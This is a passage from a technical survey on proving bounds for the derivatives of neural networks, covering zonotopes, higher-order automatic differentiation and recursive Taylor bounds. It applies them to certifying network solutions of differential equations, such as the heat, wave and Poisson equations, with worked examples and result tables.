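By Taylor's theorem, the finite difference and the first derivative differ by h/2 times the second derivative at some point between x and x + h. Turning a bound on the finite difference into a sound bound on the first derivative therefore requires a bound on the second derivative. Similarly, bounding the second derivative through a second difference requires a bound on the third or fourth derivative. Ellinas and colleagues instead compared the finite differences with automatic differentiation at 100,000 sampled points, which doesn't prove anything about the points between them.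 For first derivatives, a crude bound on the second derivative would be enough. If the second derivative never exceeds 10,000 in magnitude, the error at h = 0.000001 is at most 0.005.

A small h causes two other problems. First, in 32-bit arithmetic, with outputs close to 1, rounding errors divided by h = 0.000001 can shift the computed derivative by about 0.1. Second, bound propagation relaxes the copies of the network at x and x + h separately. If the bounds on each copy are 0.001 apart, the bounds on the difference can be 0.002 apart, and dividing by h widens that gap to 2,000.

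To search for the largest residual, Ellinas and colleagues follow its slope uphill from many starting points, then discard every piece of the domain whose proved upper bound is below the largest value found. This method suits the problem better than the usual verifiers, which need a threshold in advance. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, which they tried to use to prove that the residual was below 2 for the PDEs and below 0.1 for a model of an electrical generator connected to a power grid, an ordinary differential equation with derivatives only in time. On the PDEs, both programs ran for five hours without finishing.

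| Problem | Largest sampled residual | Bound, Ellinas and colleagues | Bound, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 1.00 | 2,808,000 | 44.7 |
| Schrödinger | 2.09 | 3,617 | 4.61 |
| Generator | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.092 |

The generator bound is as tight as possible and took 281 seconds to compute. α,β-CROWN took 453 seconds, but it was allowed to stop at any bound below 0.1, so it could have reached a tighter one. The bounds for the PDEs are useless. Ellinas and colleagues attribute this to the size of the computation and the use of tanh, and the division by h probably explains much of the rest. Their networks are also much less accurate than those of Eiras and colleagues, so the two sets of bounds are not directly comparable.

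Finite differences also work with ReLU networks, which ∂-CROWN excludes, but this is not a real advantage for second derivatives because the resulting residual depends on the step size h as much as on the network. At the kink of a single ReLU, the second difference is 1/h, which is 1,000 for h = 0.001 and 10,000 for h = 0.0001.

### From the residual to the solution's error

A proved bound ε on the residual means that the network exactly solves a slightly different equation, whose right-hand side is a function no larger than ε instead of zero. How far the network can be from the true solution depends on how strongly the equation amplifies small disturbances.

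For ordinary differential equations there is a classical answer, which Ellinas and colleagues use. Suppose the equation is u′ = g(u), where the slope of g never exceeds C in size. If the network's initial error is at most δ and its residual is at most ε, then

error at time t ≤ e^(Ct) · δ + ε · (e^(Ct) − 1)/C.

With C = 1, δ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the error bound is 0.017 at time 1 but 220 at time 10. Error in the initial condition can also dominate the bound. For the generator, whose starting angle ranges from 0 to 1, the proved bound on the initial error is 0.56, and the bound on the solution's error is 0.84 even though the residual is tiny.

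The exponential bound is often far too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the equation always amplified errors at the maximum rate. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids this bound by enclosing the true solution between two functions. The lower function must never rise faster than the equation prescribes at that function's value, and the upper function must never rise more slowly than the equation prescribes at its value. If the lower function also starts at or below the initial value, the upper function starts at or above it, and the lower function never exceeds the upper, then a true solution exists between them.

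One of their examples is the logistic equation for population growth, u′ = u(1 − u/2), with u(0) = 0.5 and t from 0 to 10. Here C is 1 for u between 0 and 2, so the exponential bound would be useless by t = 10. The constants 0.5 and 2 already form a valid pair of lower and upper functions. The equation gives u′ = 0.375 at u = 0.5, which is above the lower function's slope of zero, and u′ = 0 at u = 2, which equals the upper function's slope.

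To get a narrower enclosure, Tanaka and Yatabe first train an ordinary PINN, then train two more networks that output the distances from its solution to the lower and upper bounds. The design of these networks keeps the distances within a chosen tolerance. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding then checks the two inequalities over the whole time range, starting with 100 pieces and halving any that remain undecided. This check usually takes a few seconds, and the proof covers rounding errors. The inequalities contain only first derivatives, and the three test problems are all first-order ordinary differential equations.

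For PDEs, ∂-CROWN has no theorem that converts a residual bound into a bound on the solution's error. Some equations have more than one solution, and the error formulas that exist rely on special properties of the equation. Tanaka and Yatabe point out that these formulas also need Lipschitz constants, residual bounds and bounds on higher derivatives, which users often estimate from samples. Sound derivative bounds could supply these values instead.

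The evidence for PDEs is otherwise empirical. Eiras and colleagues saved their Burgers network at several stages of training and compared it with a numerical solver at a million points. The largest residual and the largest solution error tended to fall together. Equations with larger residuals also had larger maximum errors, which were 0.004 for Burgers, 0.86 for Allen-Cahn and 0.99 for diffusion-sorption. The true solutions range over [−1, 1] for Burgers and Allen-Cahn and [0, 1] for diffusion-sorption, so the last two networks are far off at some points, although the Allen-Cahn network's average error was only 0.008.

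However, a solution with a large residual can still be accurate. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000t) to an exact solution changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its time derivative, and therefore the residual, by up to 10.

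## Higher-order automatic differentiation with zonotopes

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by splitting a program into elementary steps, such as additions, products and exponentials, and applying the rules of calculus to each step. Unlike finite differences, it is exact apart from rounding. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to bound this computation over a region of inputs, for derivatives of any order. The construction gives linear bounds when used with zonotopes, which record how quantities depend on each other. In theory, it comes closest to linear bound propagation for derivatives of any order.

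### Carrying several derivatives through a program

In forward mode, the program computes derivatives alongside values, from the inputs to the output. For the first derivative with respect to one input, each variable becomes a pair of numbers, its value and its derivative. For a mixed second derivative, each variable has four components: its value, two first derivatives and one second derivative. If subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to x1 and x2, the rule for a product is

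(ab)₁₂ = a·b₁₂ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ + a₁₂·b.

This table shows the computation of y = (x1·x2)² at x1 = 2, x2 = 3.

| Variable | Value | ∂/∂x1 | ∂/∂x2 | ∂²/∂x1∂x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = x1·x2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y = a·a | 36 | 36 | 24 | 24 |

The last entry agrees with the formula 4·x1·x2. To differentiate twice with respect to x1, one puts a 1 in both first-derivative columns of x1 and a 0 in both first-derivative columns of x2.

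Computing a derivative of order D requires 2^D components per variable, one for each subset of the D chosen inputs. Applying nonlinear functions to these components requires the higher-order chain rule, Faà di Bruno's formula. Each pass through the program gives only one derivative of order D, so computing all of them for m inputs takes (m + D − 1) choose D passes.

| Order | Components per variable | Passes with 5 inputs | Passes with 784 inputs |
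|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 784 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 307,720 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 80.6 million |
| 4 | 16 | 70 | 15.9 billion |

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each uncertain quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise terms ε1, ε2 and so on, each of which can be any number in [−1, 1]. Quantities that share a noise term vary together. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018:

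a = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2,

b = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3.

Here a lies in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3], so intervals give [−3, 3] for 2a − b. The zonotope gives 2a − b = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which lies in [−2, 2]. This range is exact, as it is for every linear step. The name "zonotope" refers to the shape that the possible pairs (a, b) fill, a polygon symmetric about its centre.

A nonlinear step replaces the function with a line and adds a new noise term to cover the error. Take the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for x in [−1, 1], and write x = ε1. A sound form is

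σ(x) = 0.5 + 0.197ε1 + 0.034ε2.

Multiplying two forms keeps the constant and linear parts of their product and covers the rest with a new noise term. The coefficient of this term is the product of the two forms' radii, where a form's radius is the sum of the absolute values of its noise coefficients.

The sigmoid is the first derivative of softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth function that resembles the ReLU. The higher derivatives of softplus are combinations of sigmoids. For a single softplus neuron with input in [−1, 1], the rules give these bounds:

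| Derivative of softplus | True range | Intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: σ | [0.269, 0.731] | [0.269, 0.731] | [0.269, 0.731] |
| Second: σ(1 − σ) | [0.197, 0.250] | [0.072, 0.534] | [0.197, 0.303] |
| Third: σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) | [−0.091, 0.091] | [−0.247, 0.247] | [−0.140, 0.140] |

For the second derivative, interval arithmetic multiplies the upper bounds of σ and 1 − σ, both 0.731, although the two factors cannot both be large at once. In the zonotope, 1 − σ has the same noise terms as σ with opposite signs, so the linear terms of their product cancel, leaving 0.25 ± 0.231², or 0.25 ± 0.053.

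The upper bound is still too high because the product equals 0.25 minus a square, which is never negative, but the multiplication rule represents the square with a noise term that can have either sign. ∂-CROWN loses precision on (y′)² for a similar reason.

### Turning derivatives into ordinary arithmetic

Laurel and colleagues rewrite the program so that each component of each variable becomes an ordinary numerical variable. The new program uses only additions, subtractions, products, divisions, exponentials, logarithms, sigmoids and softplus functions. These are enough for derivatives of every order, because their derivatives are combinations of the same functions. The construction also covers tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid, but not ReLU.

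Any method that can soundly bound these elementary operations can now bound the derivatives. Laurel and colleagues list intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly (equivalent to CROWN) among such methods. Their soundness proof covers every order at once by showing that if the bounds at each step contain all the true values, the final bounds do too. ∂-CROWN, in contrast, needs new hand-derived lines for each derivative of the activation function.

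The way the program computes a derivative affects the bounds, even when it doesn't change the exact result. The construction therefore computes shared expressions once and reuses them. If the program in the example computed the sigmoid a second time to get 1 − σ, the second copy would have its own error term, independent of ε2, and the bounds on the second derivative would widen from [0.197, 0.303] to [0.162, 0.338]. For the same reason, the construction copies the value of an exponential into all its derivatives, and computes each derivative of 1/x from the one before. The value, the first derivatives and the second derivatives then share noise terms.

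Earlier methods did part of this. According to Laurel and colleagues, Immler used zonotopes in 2018 to bound first and second derivatives in a solver for differential equations, but he worked with written-out formulas, which scale poorly. In 2021, Jordan and Dimakis propagated zonotopes through derivative computations, but only for first derivatives.

The 2022 paper illustrates its construction on a network with two inputs in [0, 1] and two softplus neurons. For the first output, the mixed second derivative truly lies between 0.144 and 0.177. The printed zonotope gives about 0.08 to 0.26, but it contains a sign error: 1 − σ has the noise coefficients of σ without the minus sign. At x1 = x2 = 0, the printed form for the first hidden neuron allows a mixed derivative of at most 0.08, while the true value is 0.125. Correcting the sign also makes the bounds tighter. The output's mixed derivative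 then lies within

0.181 − 0.012·x1 − 0.012·x2 ± 0.023,

or between 0.134 and 0.203 over the whole box, compared with 0.073 to 0.301 for intervals. This is a pair of linear bounds on a second derivative, so it has degree one and order two.

The printed general formula for the derivatives of softplus is also wrong and gives each derivative one order too high. Both errors are easy to fix and may appear only in the text. If the sign error is also in the code, it affects the paper's second-derivative results but not its first-derivative results, which do not use 1 − σ.

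### Experiments at orders one and two

The theory covers every order, but Laurel and colleagues tested it only for orders one and two. Their only test of second derivatives used a network with 5 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 10 softplus neurons, and one output, trained to imitate a quadratic polynomial. The second derivatives measure how strongly two inputs interact, and bounding them over a region checks whether this explanation of the network holds for nearby inputs. Each region was a box extending 0.01 either side of a random point whose coordinates were drawn from between 0 and 1.

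Averaged over five trials, the zonotope bounds were 4.20 to 4.76 times narrower than the interval bounds for the five first derivatives, and 3.92 to 6.98 times narrower for the 15 distinct second derivatives. The typical gain was about the same at both orders, roughly 4.5 for first derivatives and 5 for second derivatives. These factors don't measure how close the zonotope bounds are to the true ranges.

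With zonotopes, bounding the first derivatives took 0.014 seconds and bounding the second derivatives took 0.23 seconds, about 16 times as long. Three times as many passes and twice as many components account for a factor of six. The additional products in the second-order chain rule probably explain much of the rest. With intervals, the times were 0.009 and 0.11 seconds.

For the larger networks, which classified handwritten digits, Laurel and colleagues bounded only first derivatives. They added haze to each image by replacing every pixel value x with (1 − α)x + α, where α ranges from 0 to some maximum, and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the network's output with respect to α. Since α is the only input, a single pass is enough, even though the image has 784 pixels. They compared zonotopes with their own earlier interval tool on 1,000 images.

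| Network | Largest gain over intervals | Time per image, zonotopes | Time per image, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 6× | 2.8 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 4 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 31× | 4.1 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 5 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 216× | 5.9 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 4 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 11,850× | 580 ms | 120 ms |

The gain grows with network size mainly because the interval bounds deteriorate so quickly. On the largest network, they exceeded the zonotope bounds by up to 467 million. The gain also depends on the amount of haze. On the three smaller networks, it peaked when α ranged up to about 0.03. Both methods were precise for much smaller ranges and loose for much larger ones.

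### Forward zonotopes and backward substitution

Zonotope methods and backward substitution both enclose each nonlinear function between two lines. Zonotope methods work forwards from the input, and the two lines must have the same slope because a single affine form represents both bounds. Backward substitution starts from the output and chooses one of the two lines by the sign of the coefficient, so their slopes can differ.

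The two-neuron example from the section on CROWN shows the difference. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], the zonotope's lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. CROWN has the same upper line but can use the constant 0 as the lower line, which gives [0, 3]. When a ReLU's input cannot change sign, a zonotope represents the function exactly, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains.

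The forward direction has an advantage for derivatives because bounding a product requires the ranges of both factors, and a zonotope gives these immediately as the centre plus or minus the radius. Full backward substitution needs a separate pass for each range, and a program that computes derivatives contains many more products than the original network. But every nonlinear step adds a noise term to the zonotopes, and later quantities must carry a coefficient for each term they depend on. This is probably why zonotopes took almost five times as long as intervals on the largest network, but about the same time on the smallest.

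A verifier can also use zonotopes and linear bounds together. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes PolyZono, an analysis that stores a zonotope and a pair of linear bounds for each neuron but bounds only outputs, not derivatives. The construction of Laurel and colleagues can use DeepPoly, so it would allow backward substitution through derivatives of any order, but they implemented it only for intervals and zonotopes.

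### Bounding a whole derivative rule at once

The main follow-up made first derivatives more precise instead of going to higher orders. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, observe that bounding each elementary operation separately loses precision when a derivative rule contains several. Their method, Pasado, treats the entire chain, product or quotient rule as one function. It works in three steps:

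1. It evaluates the rule on a grid of points and fits a plane through the results by linear regression.
2. It finds the largest distance between the plane and the function over the whole region. For the product rule, which has four variables, this means checking the 16 corners of the region. The chain and quotient rules also require solving equations in one variable.
3. It adds one noise term of that size, where the 2022 method would add several.

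The second step makes the plane sound, so the samples affect only its tightness. Pasado also bounds the range of each rule directly. The first derivative of a sigmoid neuron is σ(1 − σ), and for input x in [−1, 1] this gives its exact range, [0.197, 0.250].

Laurel and colleagues also tested a climate model that predicts the next global temperature from the current one. After one time step, the derivative of the new temperature with respect to the old one had these bounds:

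| Method | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.862, 0.978] | 0.116 |
| Zonotopes | [0.868, 1.013] | 0.145 |
| Pasado | [0.877, 0.976] | 0.099 |

The plain zonotope is wider than the interval here because its multiplication rule can add more error than the shared noise terms remove. Pasado therefore keeps an interval alongside each zonotope and uses the tighter lower and upper bounds. After 12 steps, only Pasado could still prove that a higher starting temperature leads to a higher final temperature.

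On image classifiers, Pasado's haze bounds were up to 182 times tighter than those of the 2022 zonotopes for a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and up to 2,750 times tighter for a large convolutional network. Pasado lowered some bounds on the convolutional network by as much as 199 billion, so the 2022 zonotope bounds were useless there, even though they were much better than interval bounds. On the first network, Pasado took 1.49 seconds per image, compared with 0.36 for the 2022 zonotopes. On the convolutional network, Pasado was slightly faster, at 191 seconds compared with 212, because it creates fewer noise terms.

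Pasado gets this precision from proofs about three specific first-order rules. The second-order chain rule, σ″(y)·y₁·y₂ + σ′(y)·y₁₂, has four variables and a different form, so it would need a new proof of where the largest error can occur. The 2022 construction handles one elementary operation at a time, which avoids the need for such proofs but makes its bounds looser.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) bounds second derivatives without zonotopes, using the fact that activation functions such as tanh always increase. It then uses these bounds to enclose the network's outputs.

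## Every order with constant bounds: recursive derivative algorithms

A method that uses constant bounds instead of linear ones can cover every order with one set of formulas. It needs only a number that limits each factor, not hand-derived lines for the derivatives of tanh or McCormick envelopes for products. In theory, the construction of Laurel and colleagues already gives such bounds when run on intervals. More recent methods use constant bounds on derivatives up to order four to certify approximate solutions of differential equations.

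### The chain rule for higher derivatives

The higher-order chain rule, Faà di Bruno's formula, is easiest to understand as a way of sorting differentiations into groups. Suppose a neuron computes σ(y), where y depends on the network's inputs, and we want to differentiate once with respect to each of x1, …, xm. There is one term for every way of dividing these m differentiations into groups. The term is a derivative of σ, whose order is the number of groups, times one derivative of y for each group. For m = 3 there are five ways. With subscripts for the derivatives of y, the result is

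σ‴·y₁·y₂·y₃ + σ″·(y₁·y₂₃ + y₂·y₁₃ + y₃·y₁₂) + σ′·y₁₂₃.

If all three differentiations are with respect to the same input, the three middle terms are equal and merge into 3σ″·y′·y″. At order four, the 15 terms merge into five:

σ⁽⁴⁾·(y′)⁴ + 6σ‴·(y′)²·y″ + 3σ″·(y″)² + 4σ″·y′·y‴ + σ′·y⁽⁴⁾.

| Order | Terms, one variable | Terms, all variables different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
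| 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 7 | 52 |

At order ten the counts are 42 and 115,975, so writing out every term is impractical for mixed derivatives of very high order, but the formula is manageable at the orders that occur in practice. Only its last term contains a derivative of y of the same order as the one we want, so an algorithm can work upwards through the orders and, within each order, forwards through the layers.

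### How far a derivative can move within a box

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, compute constant bounds on derivatives of every order for tanh networks with any number of layers. Automatic differentiation gives the value of any derivative at the centre of a box. Their algorithm then bounds how far the derivative can differ from that value anywhere in the box.

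The basic step is a rule for products. If one factor equals a at the centre and can move by at most r, and the other equals b and can move by at most s, their product can move by at most

(|a| + r)(|b| + s) − |a|·|b|.

For a = 2, b = 3, r = 0.1 and s = 0.2, this gives 2.1 × 3.2 − 6 = 0.72. The true range of the product is [5.32, 6.72], so the limit is exact on the upper side. The same rule works for any number of factors, so it covers the longer products at higher orders without a new derivation.

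For first derivatives, the algorithm goes through the network as follows:

1. The inputs of the first layer's neurons are linear in x, so the weights and the size of the box show how far each one can move.
2. This limits how far the slope tanh′ can move at each neuron.
3. The product rule, together with the absolute values of the next layer's weights, then limits how far the first derivatives of the next layer's inputs can move. Adding their size at the centre gives a bound on the gradient over the whole box.
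4. The gradient bound times the size of the box limits how far the next layer's inputs can move, and the procedure continues from step 2.

For a higher derivative, the algorithm makes another pass through the layers. In the first layer, the higher derivatives of y are always zero. In each later layer, the algorithm applies the product rule to every term of Faà di Bruno's formula, using the bounds it has already computed for lower orders, and adds up the results. Haugen and colleagues prove by induction that this is sound at every order. An earlier version of their paper gave separate explicit formulas for second and third derivatives, and only for networks with two hidden layers.

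The function f(x) = tanh(tanh x) on [−0.1, 0.1] shows one pass at order two. Let y = tanh x be the input of the outer neuron. At the centre, y′ = 1 and y″ = 0. Over the box, y′ can move by 0.0099 and y″ by 0.1974, and the gradient bound limits the movement of y to 0.101. Within that distance, tanh′(y) moves from 1 by at most 0.0101 and tanh″(y) from 0 by at most 0.1993. The two terms of f″ then give

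0.1993 × 1.0099² + 1.0101 × 0.1974 = 0.403.

The largest true value of |f″| on the box is 0.388.

This example uses the exact movement of tanh′ and tanh″. To cover every order with one formula, Haugen and colleagues expand each derivative of tanh in a Taylor series around the centre and bound the remainder with the inequality

|tanh⁽ⁿ⁾(v)| ≤ 2ⁿ⁺¹ · n! · e^(−2|v|).

This replaces the case-by-case lines of ∂-CROWN, but it is crude, giving 96 for the third derivative at v = 0 when the true size is 2. Extra Taylor terms compensate when the neuron's input moves by less than 1/2 in the box. For tanh′ at zero, with an input that moves by up to 0.1, the remainder is 0.48 after one term and 0.0018 after five. Extra terms stop helping when the input moves further than 1/2, so the boxes have to be small.

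### Certified solutions of the heat and wave equations

Haugen and colleagues use these bounds to prove that a trained network is close to the true solution of a differential equation. Their examples are the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = 0.1·Δu, and the wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = Δu, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in space. The domain is the unit interval, square or cube, for times from 0 to 1. The solution starts as a product of sines, one for each space coordinate, and stays at zero on the boundary. The approximate solution is a network multiplied by x(1 − x) for each space coordinate, so it is exactly zero on the boundary.

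For both equations, theorems known as energy estimates convert a residual into an error in the solution, which ∂-CROWN could not do for PDEs. They use the L² norm, the square root of the integral of the square, which on these domains is the root-mean-square value. For the heat equation in one space dimension, the estimate implies that, at every time,

error ≤ 4.48 · (error in the initial condition) + 4.83 · (residual),

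with all three measured as root-mean-square values. A narrow peak in the residual, which could ruin a worst-case bound, barely affects this one.

The last step is to bound the integral of the squared residual. The method divides the domain into cells, replaces the residual in each cell by its tangent plane at the centre, and integrates the square of that plane exactly. Taylor's theorem bounds the difference between the plane and the residual. Applying it requires bounds on the residual's second derivatives, and therefore on the network's derivatives up to order four.

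In effect, the method encloses the residual in each cell between two parallel planes, which gives a linear bound on a second-order expression even though the recursion itself produces only constants. The slopes come from automatic differentiation at the centre of each cell, not from propagating linear bounds through the network.

A simpler rule treats the residual as constant within each cell and needs one derivative order less, but its error shrinks in proportion to the cell size rather than to its square. With 500 cells, the estimated error for the initial condition of the one-dimensional heat equation is 0.000070. The tangent rule gives a proven bound of 0.000073, while the simpler rule gives 0.0031.

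Cancellation matters here too, because in a good solution ∂u/∂t and 0.1·Δu are nearly equal, so their difference is much smaller than either. When Haugen and colleagues bound the residual's derivatives, they evaluate such differences as a whole at the centre, then add only the amount each part can change away from it. Bounding the size of each part first would lose the cancellation.

The last column of the table is the certified error in the solution. It bounds the root-mean-square error at every time for the heat equation, and the errors in the solution's gradient and velocity for the wave equation.

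| Equation, space dimensions | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | Residual, estimated | Residual, proved | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 1 | 2 × 128 | 250,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 0.0051 |
| Heat, 2 | 3 × 128 | 67.5 million | 0.00101 | 0.00102 | 0.0037 |
| Heat, 3 | 4 × 128 | over 500 million | 0.00100 | 0.00190 | 0.0056 |
| Wave, 1 | 2 × 256 | 250,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
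| Wave, 2 | 3 × 256 | 67.5 million | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.026 |
| Wave, 3 | 3 × 256 | 1 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |

In one and two space dimensions, the proved bounds on the residual are within 5% of the estimates. In three dimensions, the proved bound is almost twice the estimate for the heat equation and 3.6 times the estimate for the wave equation, because even these grids are coarser along each side. For the heat equation, the program also split the worst cells into 16 parts, up to twice. Haugen and colleagues give no run times, so the number of cells is the only available measure of how much computation the method needs.

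The certified errors are small compared with the initial values of the heat equation's solution, but the solution decays over time. In three dimensions, its root-mean-square value falls from 0.35 to 0.018 by time 1, when an error of 0.0056 would be about 30% of that value.

### Why constant bounds converge

Constant bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink. The values and derivatives of a smooth network change little over a small box, and so do their sums and products. At each step of the recursion, the gap between the upper and lower bounds therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the box. The constant of proportionality depends on the weights and can be very large for a deep network, but it is finite on a bounded domain.

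A fine enough division therefore proves any bound that holds with some margin, but may never prove one that holds with no margin, as in the boat example.

For the heat and wave equations, Haugen and colleagues prove that the computed right-hand side of the energy estimate converges to its true value. With the tangent rule, the gap between the two shrinks with the square of the cell size. If the true right-hand side is below the chosen tolerance, their program will eventually confirm it. The program can still run forever on an accurate solution, because the energy estimate may overstate the error.

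Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, prove convergence for a method that chooses which boxes to split. Their algorithm, AdaQuad, computes both lower and upper bounds on integrals of a network's values, first derivatives and second derivatives. Interval arithmetic gives the range of the integrand in each box, and the width of that range times the volume of the box bounds the box's contribution to the error. In each round, AdaQuad selects boxes that together hold at least a fraction θ of the total error, and splits them. If splitting reduces a box's error to at most ρ times its former value, each round multiplies the total error bound by at most

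1 − θ(1 − ρ).

For the integral of x² over [0, 1], the error bound on a single box is 1, the width of the range. Halving the box gives errors of 0.125 on the left and 0.375 on the right, for a total of 0.5. With θ = 1/2, splitting only the right half is enough and reduces the total to 0.3125. For this function, the errors of a box's two halves always add up to half the box's original error, so ρ = 1/2 and the theorem guarantees a factor of at most 0.75 per round. The actual factor in this round is 0.625. This guarantee is per round, however, and later rounds can involve far more boxes.

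Gründler and colleagues also show how to bound the residual of a second-order linear PDE. Their experiments use networks with one or two inputs and include the residual of a trained PINN. For ReLU networks, AdaQuad can detect boxes where the network is linear and integrate its values there exactly. Gründler and colleagues describe their framework as the first to compute such norms with guarantees. The claim holds for two-sided bounds, but Haugen and colleagues had already computed upper bounds.

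### Neural operators with a fixed input

Intervals gave very loose residual bounds for the Burgers PINN of Eiras and colleagues. They work much better on neural operators, which take a function as input and return another function. For the Poisson equation, −u″ = a, the input is the force a at every position and the output is the solution u at every position.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, study Fourier neural operators. Each layer of such a network turns a function z into

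σ(W·z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − s)·z(s) ds),

where κ is a fixed sum of waves that the network has learned. The aim is to bound the residual at every position x for one given input function a.

A PINN takes position as its input, so bounding the residual over a box of positions starts with an uncertain input, and each layer can magnify the uncertainty. A neural operator's input is the function a, which is fixed for the certificate. The intervals only have to cover the error in computing the integrals and the change in each function between neighbouring grid points. Both shrink as the grid becomes finer.

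The integral is also easy to differentiate, because only κ has to be differentiated, not z. Its second derivative is ∫ κ″(x − s)·z(s) ds, and the formula for κ″ is exact. The rest of the layer still needs the ordinary chain rule. For smooth networks, the error of the integration rule that Hsiang and colleagues use falls exponentially with the number of points per cell.

The tests used operators with one or two Fourier layers and tanh activations, and ran on a single graphics processor. The interval width in the table is the distance between the proved lower and upper bounds on the residual. The figures are maximum values, except those for Burgers' equation, which are root-mean-square values.

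| Equation | Cells | Residual, proved | Interval width | Time | Solution error, measured | Solution error, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1 dimension | 34 million | 0.1105 | 0.00001 | 29 s | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| Helmholtz | 34 million | 0.283 | 0.0006 | 38 s | 0.0007 | 18.0 |
| Poisson, 2 dimensions | 268 million | 2.935 | 0.0011 | 533 s | 0.0049 | 0.37 |
| Burgers | 67 million | 0.270 | 0.0035 | 378 s | 0.0024 | 1.02 |

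The residual bounds are almost exact, but most of the bounds on the solution error are not. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the error is at most one eighth of the residual plus the error at the boundary, which gives a useful bound. The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, is close to resonance in this test, so a small residual could in principle come from a huge error. Because the error bound has to allow for this, the proved bound is about 26,000 times the measured error, and tighter bounds on the residual would not help.

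Much of the precision comes from fixing the input. When Hsiang and colleagues let the input function vary slightly, their interval bounds for the one-dimensional Poisson operator were 56 times as wide as the range they found by sampling. Their version of CROWN reduced the factor to 4.9, but took 31 minutes instead of half a second. They report that the bounds loosen exponentially with network depth when inputs are uncertain, and they certify their deepest network only for fixed inputs.

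The highest order they tested is four, in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic behaviour:

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ν · ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

Here a one-layer operator predicts the solution 0.1 time units ahead and then takes its output as the next input, 25 times in all. For the first eight steps the proved residual stays below 10. Around steps 9 to 11 it jumps to about 100,000, because the predicted curve develops sharp features, which a fourth derivative magnifies. The gap between the proved lower and upper bounds on the maximum residual stays below 4% throughout, so the jump reflects a failure of the model rather than a loose bound.

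At order zero, the method also scales to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one six-hour forecast, Hsiang and colleagues proved that the predicted temperature does not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in California. The highest value on the model's grid was 47.19 °C. The proof took 3.6 hours. It applies to a smooth function fitted to the weather data, because the data exist only at grid points. None of the certificates yet accounts for rounding errors in the computation.

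### The number of boxes and the number of inputs

Dividing each side of an n-dimensional box into k parts gives kⁿ smaller boxes. The error usually falls in proportion to 1/k with constant bounds and 1/k² with linear bounds. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore requires k = 100 with constant bounds and k = 10 with linear bounds.

| Inputs | Boxes, constant bounds | Boxes, linear bounds |
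|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

Linear bounds halve the exponent, which helps a lot with four or six inputs, but the number of cells still grows exponentially. The tangent planes of Haugen and colleagues have the same advantage, yet their grids grew from 250,000 cells with two inputs (space and time) to a billion with four. Keeping 500 divisions along every side would have required 62.5 billion cells.

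For neural operators, how fast the computation grows depends on the dimension of the domain, not the size of the input function. A grid with Q cells per side in d dimensions has Q^d cells. One interval pass covers all of them, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the number of cells. CROWN needs a separate backward pass for every cell, so its computation grows roughly with the number of pairs of cells, Q^(2d). Hsiang and colleagues tested Burgers' equation with uncertain inputs on a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, which has about 280 trillion such pairs, and they ran CROWN only in one dimension.

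Adaptive splitting saves the most when the error is concentrated in a small part of the domain, such as around a sharp wave front. When the error is spread evenly, almost every box needs splitting and the counts in the table apply.

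## Taylor and polynomial bounds: using curvature to tighten the output

Bounds on derivatives are also useful for properties of order zero, which concern only the network's output. A bound on the second derivatives over a box limits how far the output can deviate from a linear function there. Several methods use this limit to tighten bounds on the output. Others replace CROWN's straight lines with curves.

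### Quadratic bounds and the growth of degree

The original CROWN paper already tried curves. It bounded the ReLU by quadratic functions, but only in networks with two layers. The earlier example y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) on [−1, 1]² shows the benefit. Its true maximum is 2, and straight lines cannot give an upper bound below 3. On [−2, 2], the parabola (z + 2)²/8 lies above the ReLU and touches it at both ends. Using it for both neurons gives

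y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)²/8 + (x1 − x2 + 2)²/8 = ((x1 + 2)² + x2²)/4,
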